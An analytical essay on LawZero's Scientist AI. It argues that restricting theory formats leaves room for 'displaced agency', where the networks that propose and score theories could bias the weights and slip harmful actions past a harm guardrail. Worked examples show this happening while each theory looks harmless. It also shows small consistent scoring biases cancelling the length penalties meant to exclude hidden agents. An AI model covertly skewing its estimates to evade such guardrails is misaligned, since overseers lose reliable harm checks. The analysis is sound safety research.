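# Restricted theory formats with unrestricted proposing and scoring networks: where agency can re-enter a theory-based AI

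## How an AI that predicts through theories works

Most current AI systems answer questions with one large neural network, and people cannot easily tell which beliefs about the world produced an answer. A smaller family of designs predicts through theories, which are explicit hypotheses about how some data came about. A theory may be a causal graph, a program or a set of statements, and it assigns probabilities to observations. The system weighs many theories against the evidence and answers questions by averaging their predictions. Because people can read theories, designers can also set rules, called a theory format, for which theories the system may write down. Some researchers hope that a good format would keep hidden agents out of the system's model of the world.

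The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach goals. A Scientist AI would estimate how probable statements are and would have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, later founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that now develops the idea. LawZero expects a Scientist AI to serve as a check on AI agents and to contribute to scientific research.

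The format restricts the theories, but designers usually leave unrestricted the neural networks that write the theories, weigh them and turn them into answers. A goal that the format bars from every theory might therefore still influence the answers through which theories are chosen and how they are weighted. We call this displaced agency. It is still a conjecture, because nobody has reported a trained system that failed in exactly this way, and judging it requires some knowledge of how the system works.

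### From three theories to one number

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and a guardrail checks it. A guardrail blocks an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.10 and the format permits only three relevant theories. The action causes harm with probability 0.01 if theory A is right, 0.05 if theory B is right, and 0.90 if theory C is right. Bayesian statistics, the standard mathematics for revising beliefs in light of evidence, combines these into a single probability of harm.

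The calculation starts from a prior, which is the weight given to a theory before looking at the data. Bengio and colleagues use a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down in some chosen language. This favors shorter theories, as Occam's razor does, but a theory's length depends on the language. They call the choice of language important and do not settle it. If theories A and B are equally long and C is two bits longer, their relative priors are 1, 1 and 1/4.

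The likelihood is the probability that a theory gives to the data already observed. Suppose A and B fit the data equally well, while C makes the same data twice as probable. The relative likelihoods are then 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by the relative priors of 1, 1 and 1/4 gives 1, 1 and 1/2. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.5, gives posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are the theories' weights given the data.

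To answer the question about harm, the system averages the three predictions using those weights.

| Theory | Relative prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior | Harm if the theory is right | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 1.0 | | 0.204 |

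The estimate is 0.204, about twice the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action. Nearly 90% of the estimate comes from C, a theory that is probably false.

Averaging matters here because a system that committed to a single theory would be overconfident. If it picked the theory with the highest posterior, it would use A or B, report a harm probability of 0.01 or 0.05, and allow the action. If it picked the theory that best fits the data, roughly as ordinary maximum-likelihood training does, it would use C and report 0.90. Bengio and colleagues base much of their safety case on the argument that when several explanations remain plausible given the evidence and one of them implies danger, a cautious system should keep that one in the sum.

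Weights also change, as they should, when new evidence arrives. If a further observation is four times as probable under A and B as under C, C's product falls from 1/2 to 1/8, its posterior falls to about 0.06, and the estimated harm drops to about 0.08. The guardrail would now allow the same action, even though the content of the theories hasn't changed.

### Why networks do the calculation

Three theories are easy to list, but a realistic format permits every causal graph or program that someone could write within its rules. Nobody can list all of those, let alone add up their products. Inference within each theory is also difficult, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with wet grass. It is easy to state how probable wet grass is given rain, but inferring rain from wet grass requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of other circumstances that nobody mentioned.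 Twenty unmentioned yes-or-no circumstances have more than a million combinations, and each additional one doubles the number.

Statisticians have long had ways to approximate such sums. The best known is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to the next, using the score of each proposed candidate to decide whether to move there. The method can be slow, it has to start again for each new question, and it can get stuck in one cluster of good candidates and miss another. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. Designers train a network once to output approximate posterior samples or probabilities, and answering each question then takes little more computation than a single run of the network.

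This saving has a drawback. According to *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026), the older method continually corrects its proposals by evaluating the target, whereas the amortized network has to store what it found during training in a learned policy. Any errors left in that policy when training ends will go into the answers, unless a later step catches them.

The amortized method that Scientist AI draws on most is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It learns to build objects piece by piece, producing each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. According to the history in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026), Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a form of reinforcement learning designed to produce varied results. Researchers have since used GFlowNets to search for molecules, to reconstruct evolutionary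 trees and, in the use closest to proposing theories, to learn causal structure.

If each theory's score is its prior times its likelihood, the scores in the toy system are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1/2 for C. These scores can be pictured as 2.5 units of water flowing through a branching channel with one outlet per theory. At the first fork, two units flow down the branch that keeps to short mechanisms and leads to A and B, and half a unit flows down the branch that adds a longer mechanism and leads to C. A network that follows the flow takes the first branch with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8, and then finishes A or B with equal chance. It therefore outputs A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C 20 percent, which is exactly the posterior.

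In training, the network adjusts its estimates of the flows until the flow into each half-built object equals the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished object equals that object's score. *GFlowState* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that a network meeting these conditions samples objects in proportion to their scores. Nobody has to work out the 2.5 beforehand. A network trained only to maximize the score would settle on A or B and never output C, so the guardrail would lose the one theory that triggers it.

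All of this holds exactly only when the training error reaches zero. Otherwise, a GFlowNet can get the details of a good theory slightly wrong, or miss a whole region of good theories because training never led it there. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. A searcher can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. More computing power brings the network closer to the right distribution, a point Bengio and colleagues emphasize. They also noted in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

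### Scientist AI in 2025

The February 2025 design has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories, each a set of causally linked statements in ordinary or formal language. Its output is meant to approximate the posterior over theories, so a theory's weight is in effect how often the world model produces it. The inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories.

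Bengio and colleagues explain the split with the game of Go, where the rules take about a page of code but playing well takes a large network. They expect that a compact description of how the world works may likewise need far less data to learn than the skill of answering questions about it. Once the world model has plausible theories, it can simulate as many examples as the available computing power allows, and the inference machine can train on them. The inference machine keeps no memory from one query to the next, so the same query always gets the same answer.

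Weighing a theory requires calculating its likelihood, and for any theory about part of a large world, that calculation runs into the wet-grass problem again. The proposal is for the inference machine to estimate the likelihoods too. The network that answers questions would then also help decide how much each theory counts, so an error in that network could affect the final answer both directly and through the theories' weights.

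### The 2026 version

By July 2026 the design had changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds it around one network, the Predictor, written Q. Given a context x and a statement y, the Predictor estimates the probability that y is true, written Q(y | x). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input might be the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output 0.05.

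The theories are still part of the mathematics that defines the Predictor's target. That target is the posterior that follows from a fixed dataset and a prior over causal models, each a program that specifies how every variable depends on its direct causes and on chance. But the system never lists those causal models with their weights. The Predictor has to absorb them, and users access them by asking questions. LawZero likens the Predictor to a network of theories that one can query.

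Much of the design concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities that a theory uses to explain observations. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explained that each variable is defined by a piece of natural-language text, so there are as many possible variables as there are properties of the world one could describe. The most important kind is the truth of a reported claim. Before training, a processing step changes "X" in ordinary text to "someone wrote X" and attaches the source and date. Whether X is true then becomes a latent variable, one possible cause of the fact that somebody wrote it. Training must also not depend on what predictions cause once the system releases them, a requirement called consequence invariance.

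A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a query. It can also suggest a structure that links them, such as a chain of argument or, for a mathematical conjecture, a proof sketch. The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and how probable the answer is if the statement holds, and the system averages over several samples. The Predictor can also answer in one step, without the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues compare this direct route to quick intuition and expect it to be less coherent.

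Ideally the two routes agree. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests this kind of agreement in ordinary language models, identifies the condition as the law of total probability. In the toy system, the Explainer might propose the statement "theory C is right", to which the Predictor should give probability 0.2. Harm has probability 0.90 if the statement is true and 0.03, the average of A and B, if it is false. The longer route therefore gives 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.03, which is 0.204 again. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.08, at least one of its probabilities would be wrong.

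Ordinary code called the Scaffold surrounds these networks. It calls the Predictor and any other tools and determines what to release. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) stresses that this code is separate and open to audit, so that any agency the system needs is in code people can examine. The Scaffold also contains the guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how probable certain harms are with and without the release. If the difference is too large, the Scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 percent, so the Scaffold withholds the answer. The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, a rescaling of probability that makes small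 risks easier to compare. The toy system keeps the plain threshold of the 2025 design.

The system has three components, whose names have changed between publications but whose functions have not. A proposer generates candidate theories or explanatory statements. A scorer estimates how well a theory explains the data, or how probable a statement is. An answering network uses the weighted theories to compute the probability shown to the user.

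| Job | Scientist AI, 2025 | Scientist AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | World model | Explainer, also called the generator |
| Scorer | Inference machine, which estimates likelihoods | Predictor, also called the estimator |
| Answering network | Inference machine | Predictor, alone or averaging over the Explainer's statements |
| Release of answers | Guardrail with a harm threshold | Scaffold, with the Predictor as guardrail |

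The match is imperfect because the 2025 world model both proposes theories and weights them by how often it produces each one. The Explainer only proposes theories, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. In both versions, though, a single network does the scoring and the answering.

LawZero holds these components to different standards. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that only the estimator has to be strictly neutral. They would let the generator produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them afterwards. They model this on proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

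### What LawZero means by agency

Whether a component counts as neutral or free depends on what we mean by an agent. LawZero's account of agency has three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, a scale can only display weights. A language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favor behavior that brings about the preferred outcome. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. On this account, an image classifier that learns only to match its data is not goal-directed, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does have a preference. The third pillar, intelligence, covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

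A system counts as an agent to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars of intelligence, affordances and goals. Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they worry about, so removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control. The 2026 overview makes the weaker claim that removing one substantially reduces the risk. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence and cuts back the other two. Its affordances are limited to reporting probabilities, and its training is supposed to leave it without goals. The developers think limiting one pillar might be enough, but they limit two in case a safeguard fails.

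A system that fits this description could still contain an agent inside one of its theories. Bengio and colleagues trace this worry to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who raised it in 2016. A theory might predict well by describing a capable reasoner with its own aims. The reasoner could predict past data accurately, which would give the theory a high posterior weight, and then distort the one prediction that matters to its aims. Designers restrict the format of theories to rule out ones like this, or at least to make them too long or too inaccurate to carry much weight.

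## What a restriction on theories guarantees and what it leaves open

Suppose the format works perfectly, so that nobody can write down a theory with a hidden agent in it. One might conclude that no hidden goal can affect the system's answers. The reasoning goes like this:

1. No theory in the format contains an agent.
2. Every answer is a weighted average of the theories' predictions.
3. The weights are the true posterior.
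4. So no goal shapes the answers.

The first three steps have counterparts in the 2025 design, although Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim than premise 1. They argue that putting an agent into a theory would make it longer and less accurate. Ten extra bits of agentic instructions would divide the theory's prior by 1,024, and any computing power used for the agent's plans would be unavailable for predicting the data. The theory would still keep a little weight. The stronger form of premise 1 can be accepted for the sake of argument, because the conclusion depends mostly on premise 3.

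The format, the prior and the data together determine the posterior, and none of them depends on what happens after the system releases an answer. Bengio and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026. If two possible futures follow the same past and the prior treats them alike, swapping them leaves the posterior's answers unchanged. The posterior therefore can't favor one future because someone would prefer it. The proof takes the prior and the data as given. The paper excludes cases where someone has engineered either one to steer the answers, and in those cases even a perfectly computed posterior could be harmful.

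Bengio and colleagues go further and say that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If so, premise 3 nearly implies the conclusion without premise 1. Their view seems right for agents that a theory describes as part of the world, such as criminals whose behavior the system has to predict. It is less convincing for the case that worried Christiano, where the agent produces the theory's predictions and can distort them, so premise 1 is still useful there.

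But no format can guarantee premise 3. A format determines which theories may appear and affects the prior through their length. Networks then estimate the weights, and a network can give a harmless theory far too much or far too little weight. Earlier work on guardrails also depends on estimating such weights. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on the probability that an action causes harm. These bounds hold only with some probability, and estimating them takes enough computing power to approximate the posterior over theories.

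### How far the weights can move an answer

If premise 3 fails completely, so that the weights can be anything, premises 1 and 2 still keep the answer between the lowest and highest predictions of the permitted theories, but it can take any value in that range.

The answer always lies between the lowest and highest of the theories' predictions. If the predictions are p₁, …, pₙ and their weights are w₁, …, wₙ, which are non-negative and sum to 1, the answer is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. Replacing every prediction with the lowest one can't increase this sum. Because the weights sum to 1, the new sum equals the lowest prediction, so the answer can't be below it. The same reasoning with the highest prediction gives the upper limit.

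The network can make the average equal any value t between the lowest and highest predictions by giving the theory with the highest prediction a weight of (t − lowest) / (highest − lowest) and the theory with the lowest prediction the remaining weight. If the network must give every theory some weight, it can't reach either endpoint, but it can still reach every value between them.

In the toy system, the lowest prediction is A's 0.01 and the highest is C's 0.90. A weight of w on C and 1 − w on A gives an answer of 0.01 + 0.89w. To report a harm probability of 0.05, a network would put about 4.5 percent of the weight on C, and to report 0.50, about 55 percent. The correct answer is 0.204, but the network can report any number from 0.01 to 0.90 without changing any of the three theories.

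A restricted format can guarantee safety on a question when every theory it permits gives a safe answer. For example, if the most optimistic permitted theory gave a harm probability of 0.12, no weighting of the theories could bring the answer below the guardrail's threshold of 0.10, so the guardrail would always block the action.

Smaller errors in the weights can do less damage. If a network misplaces a share d of the total weight, the answer moves by at most d times the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. The gap in the toy system is 0.89. Moving 12 percentage points of weight from C to A therefore lowers the answer from 0.204 to about 0.097, which is low enough for the guardrail to allow the action.

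In work on robust Bayesian inference, which is closely related to this result, statisticians study how much a conclusion could change if the prior were different. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) computes the tightest bounds on posterior values over a given set of priors. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) gives methods for finding such ranges when the set is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members.

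The connection is exact when every theory gives the observed data nonzero probability. Any set of weights is then the correct posterior for some prior, found by dividing each weight by the theory's likelihood and normalizing. A network that can give the theories any weights is therefore as unconstrained as a statistician who may pick any prior after seeing which answer it produces. Robust statisticians, however, vary the prior because reasonable people may disagree about it, whereas the designers of a Scientist AI choose one prior and the answers vary because a network may fail to apply it.

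### One theory, agreeing theories and a rich format

How much the range result matters depends on what the format permits. Suppose it permits only theory A. The weight on A is then 1 and the answer is 0.01, so a goal in the scoring network cannot change the answer. But the system also cannot learn that A is wrong, because a lone theory keeps a posterior of 1 however badly it fits the evidence. If the world resembles C, the guardrail will allow the harmful action every time.

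A format can also permit many theories that happen to agree on a question. If a user asks whether the action will finish within an hour, and A, B and C all give a probability of 0.97, the answer is 0.97 under any weights. If their predictions range from 0.96 to 0.98, a dishonest network can shift the answer by at most two percentage points. But this protection applies to each question separately. The same three theories may agree about how long the action takes and disagree about whether it causes harm.

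Evidence can give some protection even when the theories disagree, by concentrating the posterior on one of them. In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) studied how much the expected cost of a decision changes under the worst perturbation of the posterior, and found that this sensitivity vanishes as the posterior's variance shrinks to zero. If theory C has a true posterior of 0.001, a network that inflates its relative weight tenfold still gives it only about 1 percent. But a network that can set the weights without limit could give C a high probability. Gotoh and colleagues also found that learning does not remove sensitivity to errors in the likelihood model, so a concentrated posterior would not protect against every kind of mistake.

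The questions that matter most for a guardrail are often unsettled. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* starts from the premise that different plausible hypotheses can predict very different outcomes. There is likely to be little direct evidence about an action that is both novel and dangerous.

The format LawZero has in mind is much richer than either of these cases. The 2026 paper allows causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and gives every one a prior above zero. Any model that fits the past data can be given an exception that makes harm almost certain in some circumstance that has never arisen, or a different exception that makes harm almost impossible there. Both new models fit the past data exactly as well as the original, so the permitted predictions for that circumstance run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the range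 result rules out almost nothing.

A correct posterior gives little weight to theories with these exceptions. If an exception takes 20 extra bits to write, the theory containing it has a prior about a millionth of the original's and barely affects the average. Bengio and colleagues also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, so a model can't include a new law of nature that applies only in the future. A shared mechanism could still behave differently in unfamiliar circumstances, and then only the posterior weights keep the answer reasonable.

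Ordinary, respectable models can also disagree enough to leave a lot of room for selection, even without contrived exceptions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different underlying models and personas and had them test hypotheses on identical data. The agents reached different but defensible conclusions. According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the choice of model and persona could steer the results even among methodologically sound analyses, and 86 percent of the reports passed an independent AI review.

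*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a similar study in which 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about market quality on trading data for one stock fund. A single methodological choice could account for nearly all of the variation in the estimates, and agents that made the same choice differed little in how they carried it out. In the first of these experiments, the researchers did the steering by assigning the personas, so it isn't evidence that a model would steer results toward a goal of its own. But together the experiments show that reviewing each analysis separately isn't enough, because someone who chooses among acceptable analyses can largely choose the conclusion.

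Adding theories to the class a format permits can widen the range of possible answers but cannot narrow it. Designers still have good reason to add them, because the accuracy argument in the 2026 paper assumes that at least one permitted causal model is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the generality of the language. A format rich enough to explain the world therefore leaves more of the answer to be determined by the network, which makes the system's safety depend more on the weights.

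### Displaced agency and three similar failures

Displaced agency is goal-directed influence that a system exerts through its choice and weighting of theories, while no theory contains the goal. For this to happen, every theory must be harmless when read by itself, and the weights, or the set of theories that receive any weight, must differ from what the posterior requires in a way that favors some outcome in the world.

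The last condition separates displaced agency from random approximation error. If a network reports 0.08 when the correct answer is 0.204, that one mistake doesn't reveal which failure occurred. If its other mistakes are scattered, with some harms estimated too high and some too low, the likely cause is limited training. But suppose it underestimates harm mainly for actions that would give a certain AI agent more computing power, and is accurate about everything else. Suppose also that the errors would have favored a different agent if the network had learned to favor that one. This pattern looks like a preference, which is what Fornasiere and colleagues mean by goal-directedness.

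A reader who understood a theory well enough could find an agent inside it, and a better format could ban that agent. With displaced agency, the goal is outside the theories, so the same reader could check A, B and C line by line and approve all three. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that requiring the system to give explicit causal reasoning will make any preferences in the estimator harder to hide. That would help if the reasoning included the weights and somebody could check them, but a list of harmless theories would not be enough.

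A format can also have a loophole, where its rules permit something their designers did not intend. In a possible example from the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the generator could specify the parameters of a specialized machine learning predictor when no compact theory explains the data. They call this "a solution of last resort" and expect it to be rare, because a long list of parameters lengthens the theory and so lowers its prior.

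Whether learned predictors would be rare depends on how much data there is. Suppose, for illustration, that a small learned predictor has 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each. Its length penalty is then 8,000 bits more than that of a theory of negligible length. If it predicts each observation better by an average of a tenth of a bit, it gains 10,000 bits after 100,000 observations, and its posterior probability would be much higher than the shorter theory's. The length penalty stays fixed while the advantage grows with the data, so learned predictors could become common in fields where data is plentiful and nobody has found a short explanation. Such a theory would satisfy the format but contain a small network that people can't read, so premise 1 would no longer be secure. The designers could prevent this by banning large blocks of parameters, with some loss of accuracy, but the ban wouldn't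 restrict how the system weights the remaining theories.

| Failure | Premise that fails | Do the errors favor an outcome? | Could a stricter format prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inside a theory | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Loophole in the format | 1 | Only if the unreadable part has a goal | Yes |
| Random approximation error | 3 | No | No |
| Displaced agency | 3 | Yes | No |

LawZero locates the problem in much the same place. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered a malicious process hidden in the Predictor's parameters that gives plausible explanations but underestimates harm in a coordinated way. They classify it as a deviation of the Predictor from the posterior, not as a property of the posterior.

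### One correct answer per question

LawZero's main reply is that training gives the network no freedom to choose. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call it critical that each question has only one valid probability, because if several answers were equally correct, a hidden agentic process could pick the one it preferred. They therefore use a training objective with a single best solution. In the 2026 version, the training loss is zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. In the toy system, this narrows the range of 0.01–0.90 to one permissible number, 0.204.

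Bengio and colleagues discuss some exceptions. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. They would have the system detect and reject such questions.

Another difficulty is that a forecast can affect its own accuracy. A forecast that a bank will probably fail may start a run, while a reassuring forecast may prevent one, so either could turn out to be right. The 2026 design treats the release of a forecast as an intervention whose effects the Predictor can estimate, which keeps the training target unique. If several forecasts would each be accurate once released, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

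With those exceptions handled, the reply works for a network that reaches the optimum. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that real networks won't. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) supports them, reporting that the average score of a GFlowNet's samples can stay below the target average even after long training. Later methods may do better, but the guarantee applies only to exact solutions.

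Suppose two networks each answer 1,000 questions and end training just short of the optimum, with a loss of about 0.0001. The loss is the average squared difference between a network's answers and the correct ones. The first network is off by 0.01 on every question. Where the correct harm estimate is 0.204, it reports at least 0.194, and the guardrail blocks the action as it should. The second is exactly right on 991 questions. On the other nine, all about harm, it reports 0.099 instead of 0.204, and the guardrail allows nine dangerous actions. The two losses are practically the same, so the loss can't be used to distinguish the networks. With a million questions, the same loss would allow about 9,000 such errors.

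LawZero would require safety questions to get a minimum share of the weight in training, so training would penalize errors like these more heavily. They could still happen, because according to the 2026 paper, there may still be rare questions on which the Predictor is overconfident after any finite amount of training.

In the abstract for the GS AI seminar *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether the optimization that trains the estimated posterior could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. It would be hard to rule this out by directly checking the weights the network gives to theories. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) describes a bound on how much weight a network misplaces, but computing it requires the correct, normalized probabilities. Those are easy to work out for three theories, but nobody can work them out for a rich format,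 which is why the designers trained a network. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the Bayesian harm bound, raises the general question of whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish.

LawZero's second reply, for networks that fall short, is that very few of the ways a network can be slightly wrong are dangerous. Bengio has said that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper turns this idea into a theorem, grouping Predictors by their training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any group. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C times R. If R were one in a trillion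 and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The theorem follows directly from the definitions, so the dispute is about whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They illustrate this with a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 errors about each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They argue that C is small because training includes no signal about the effects of the Predictor's answers.

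The paper presents the chatbot calculation only as a rough illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would fail badly in a case of displaced agency. A network that had learned to give too little weight to theories like C would underestimate harm on every question where such theories matter, so one learned bias could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The paper warns of something similar, that its estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can change a great deal with little increase in loss. Nobody can yet compute C or R for a realistic network. As Bengio and colleagues point out, searching for dangerous Predictors at a given loss could refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find any would not prove it.

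## Steering by how theories are scored

A theory's weight depends on its likelihood. The toy system was given relative likelihoods of 1, 1 and 2. In a realistic system, a neural network would have to estimate them, and an error in its estimates would change a theory's weight without changing the theory itself.

### Why a network estimates the likelihoods

For a narrow theory, anyone can calculate the likelihood exactly. If the theory is that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the probability of two heads followed by a tail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. The likelihood is harder to calculate for a broad theory because the theory and the data each describe only part of the world.

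Suppose a theory holds that a drug makes 80 percent of people with a certain gene drowsy, and 10 percent of everyone else. A clinic's record describes a drowsy patient but doesn't mention the gene, so the calculation has to cover both possibilities. If 30 percent of patients carry the gene, the probability of a drowsy patient is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. In general, if u stands for one combination of all the facts that nobody mentioned,

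P(data | theory) = Σᵤ P(u | theory) × P(data | theory, u).

Each extra yes-or-no fact, such as whether the patient slept badly, doubles the number of terms in the sum, as it did with the wet grass. The sum also depends on numbers that appear in neither the theory nor the record. For example, a scorer that put the share of gene carriers at 25 percent would get 0.275 instead of 0.31. Someone could therefore check every line of the theory, find nothing wrong, and still not know what likelihood the scorer would give it.

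Cognitive scientists have the same difficulty with models of how people make quick choices. *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making* describes a method that trains a network on simulated choices and reaction times to approximate the likelihood, which ordinary Bayesian methods then use. The method was about as accurate as an earlier network-based one and used a millionth as many simulations. In the 2025 design of Scientist AI, the inference machine would do this job for theories about any subject.

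### How the scores affect their own training data

The inference machine would then judge the same theories that supply its training examples, which creates a loop:

1. The inference machine estimates how probable the data are under each theory.
2. The world model learns to produce theories in proportion to their prior times that estimate.
3. The theories it produces generate simulated examples, and the inference machine trains on them.
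4. The inference machine answers users' questions and estimates likelihoods again.

An error in the first step can affect the third. If the inference machine underrates theory C, the world model produces C less often. Fewer simulated examples then come from worlds in which C is true, so the inference machine gets less practice at working out what C implies, including how well C explains the data.

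An invented calculation shows two ways this could go. It measures errors in likelihood in nats, a logarithmic unit. Underrating a theory by one nat means dividing its likelihood by about 2.72. Suppose that halving C's share of the training examples doubles the error about C, and that the system goes through the loop repeatedly. If the scorer starts by underrating C by 0.1 nats, C's weight falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent and stays there. If it starts by underrating C by 0.5 nats, the weight falls to 13 percent, then 10, then 9, and keeps falling. In the fourth round, the harm estimate drops below the threshold of 0.10 and the guardrail allows the action. By the ninth round, C's weight is almost zero.

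Something similar may happen in simulation-based inference, a field in which scientists use a simulator to estimate quantities they can't observe. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested several methods that work in rounds, using the current posterior to decide which simulations to run next. They suggest, as a possible explanation of their results, that if the posterior wrongly excludes some values, the next round will include few simulations that could correct the mistake, and the overconfidence may grow with each round.

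Designers can weaken the loop. GFlowNet training can concentrate on cases where the approximation is poor, rather than drawing examples in proportion to the current weights. Bengio and colleagues also suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory as a hypothesis to evaluate. That would keep a known theory from disappearing just because the world model stopped producing it, but the evaluation would still rely on the inference machine's likelihoods.

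The 2026 design has a similar loop, because the Predictor learns from the probabilities it assigns to the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. They expect the coherence requirement to expose arguments that look plausible but don't support their conclusions.

Coherence can't expose every error in the weights. Suppose the Predictor gives theory C a probability of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.20. Reasoning through C then gives a harm estimate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.047. If the Predictor's direct answer is also 0.047, the two estimates agree but are both wrong. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare C's weight with the prior and the data, which again requires C's likelihood.

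### How small errors add up

When observations are independent given a theory, their combined likelihood is the product of their separate probabilities. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum, so if the same error repeats on every observation, the total error grows in proportion to the amount of data.

Suppose the scorer underrates C by 0.005 nats on each observation and scores A and B exactly. The true likelihoods stay at 1, 1 and 2.

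| Observations | Total underrating of C, in nats | Weight of C | Harm estimate | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.204 | Blocks |
| 100 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.145 | Blocks |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8% | 0.103 | Blocks |
| 300 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.076 | Allows |
| 500 | 2.5 | 2% | 0.047 | Allows |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.2% | 0.031 | Allows |

The guardrail begins to allow the action after about 210 observations. By 500, the estimate has fallen to less than a quarter of its correct value.

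Random errors of the same size do far less damage because they mostly cancel. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, 500 of them typically add up to about 0.11 nats in either direction. That would move the harm estimate to about 0.19 or 0.22, and the guardrail would still block the action.

If an event has a probability of 0.5 under C, the scorer can introduce an error of 0.005 nats by reporting 0.4975, but it would have to do this for whichever outcome occurred. A coherent scorer that lowers the probability of "yes" must raise the probability of "no", so on balanced data most of the effect cancels. To lose an average of 0.005 nats per observation, it would have to report 0.45 for "yes" every time. Coherence therefore makes this bias about twenty times larger in probability, and easier to notice. It gives less protection if the network has memorized the fixed dataset and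 can lower its estimate for each outcome that occurred.

The bias also matters less when the evidence clearly separates the theories. If C predicted each observation 0.02 nats better than A and B but lost 0.005 nats per observation to the bias, it would still gain 7.5 nats on them over 500 observations and come to dominate. A small bias decides the result only when the theories fit past observations about equally well. This is likely to be common for a guardrail, because theories may make the same predictions about everyday events but different ones about an action that nobody has tried.

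The same arithmetic weakens one of the main arguments against agents inside theories. Bengio and colleagues calculated in 2025 that ten extra bits of agentic instructions divide a theory's prior by 1,024, a penalty of about 6.9 nats. This penalty is fixed for a given theory, but a scorer's bias toward the theory adds up over observations. If the scorer overrates the theory by 0.007 nats per observation, 1,000 observations are enough to cancel the penalty. Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate agentic behavior to need many more than ten bits, but 100,000 observations with the same bias would cancel about 1,000 bits.

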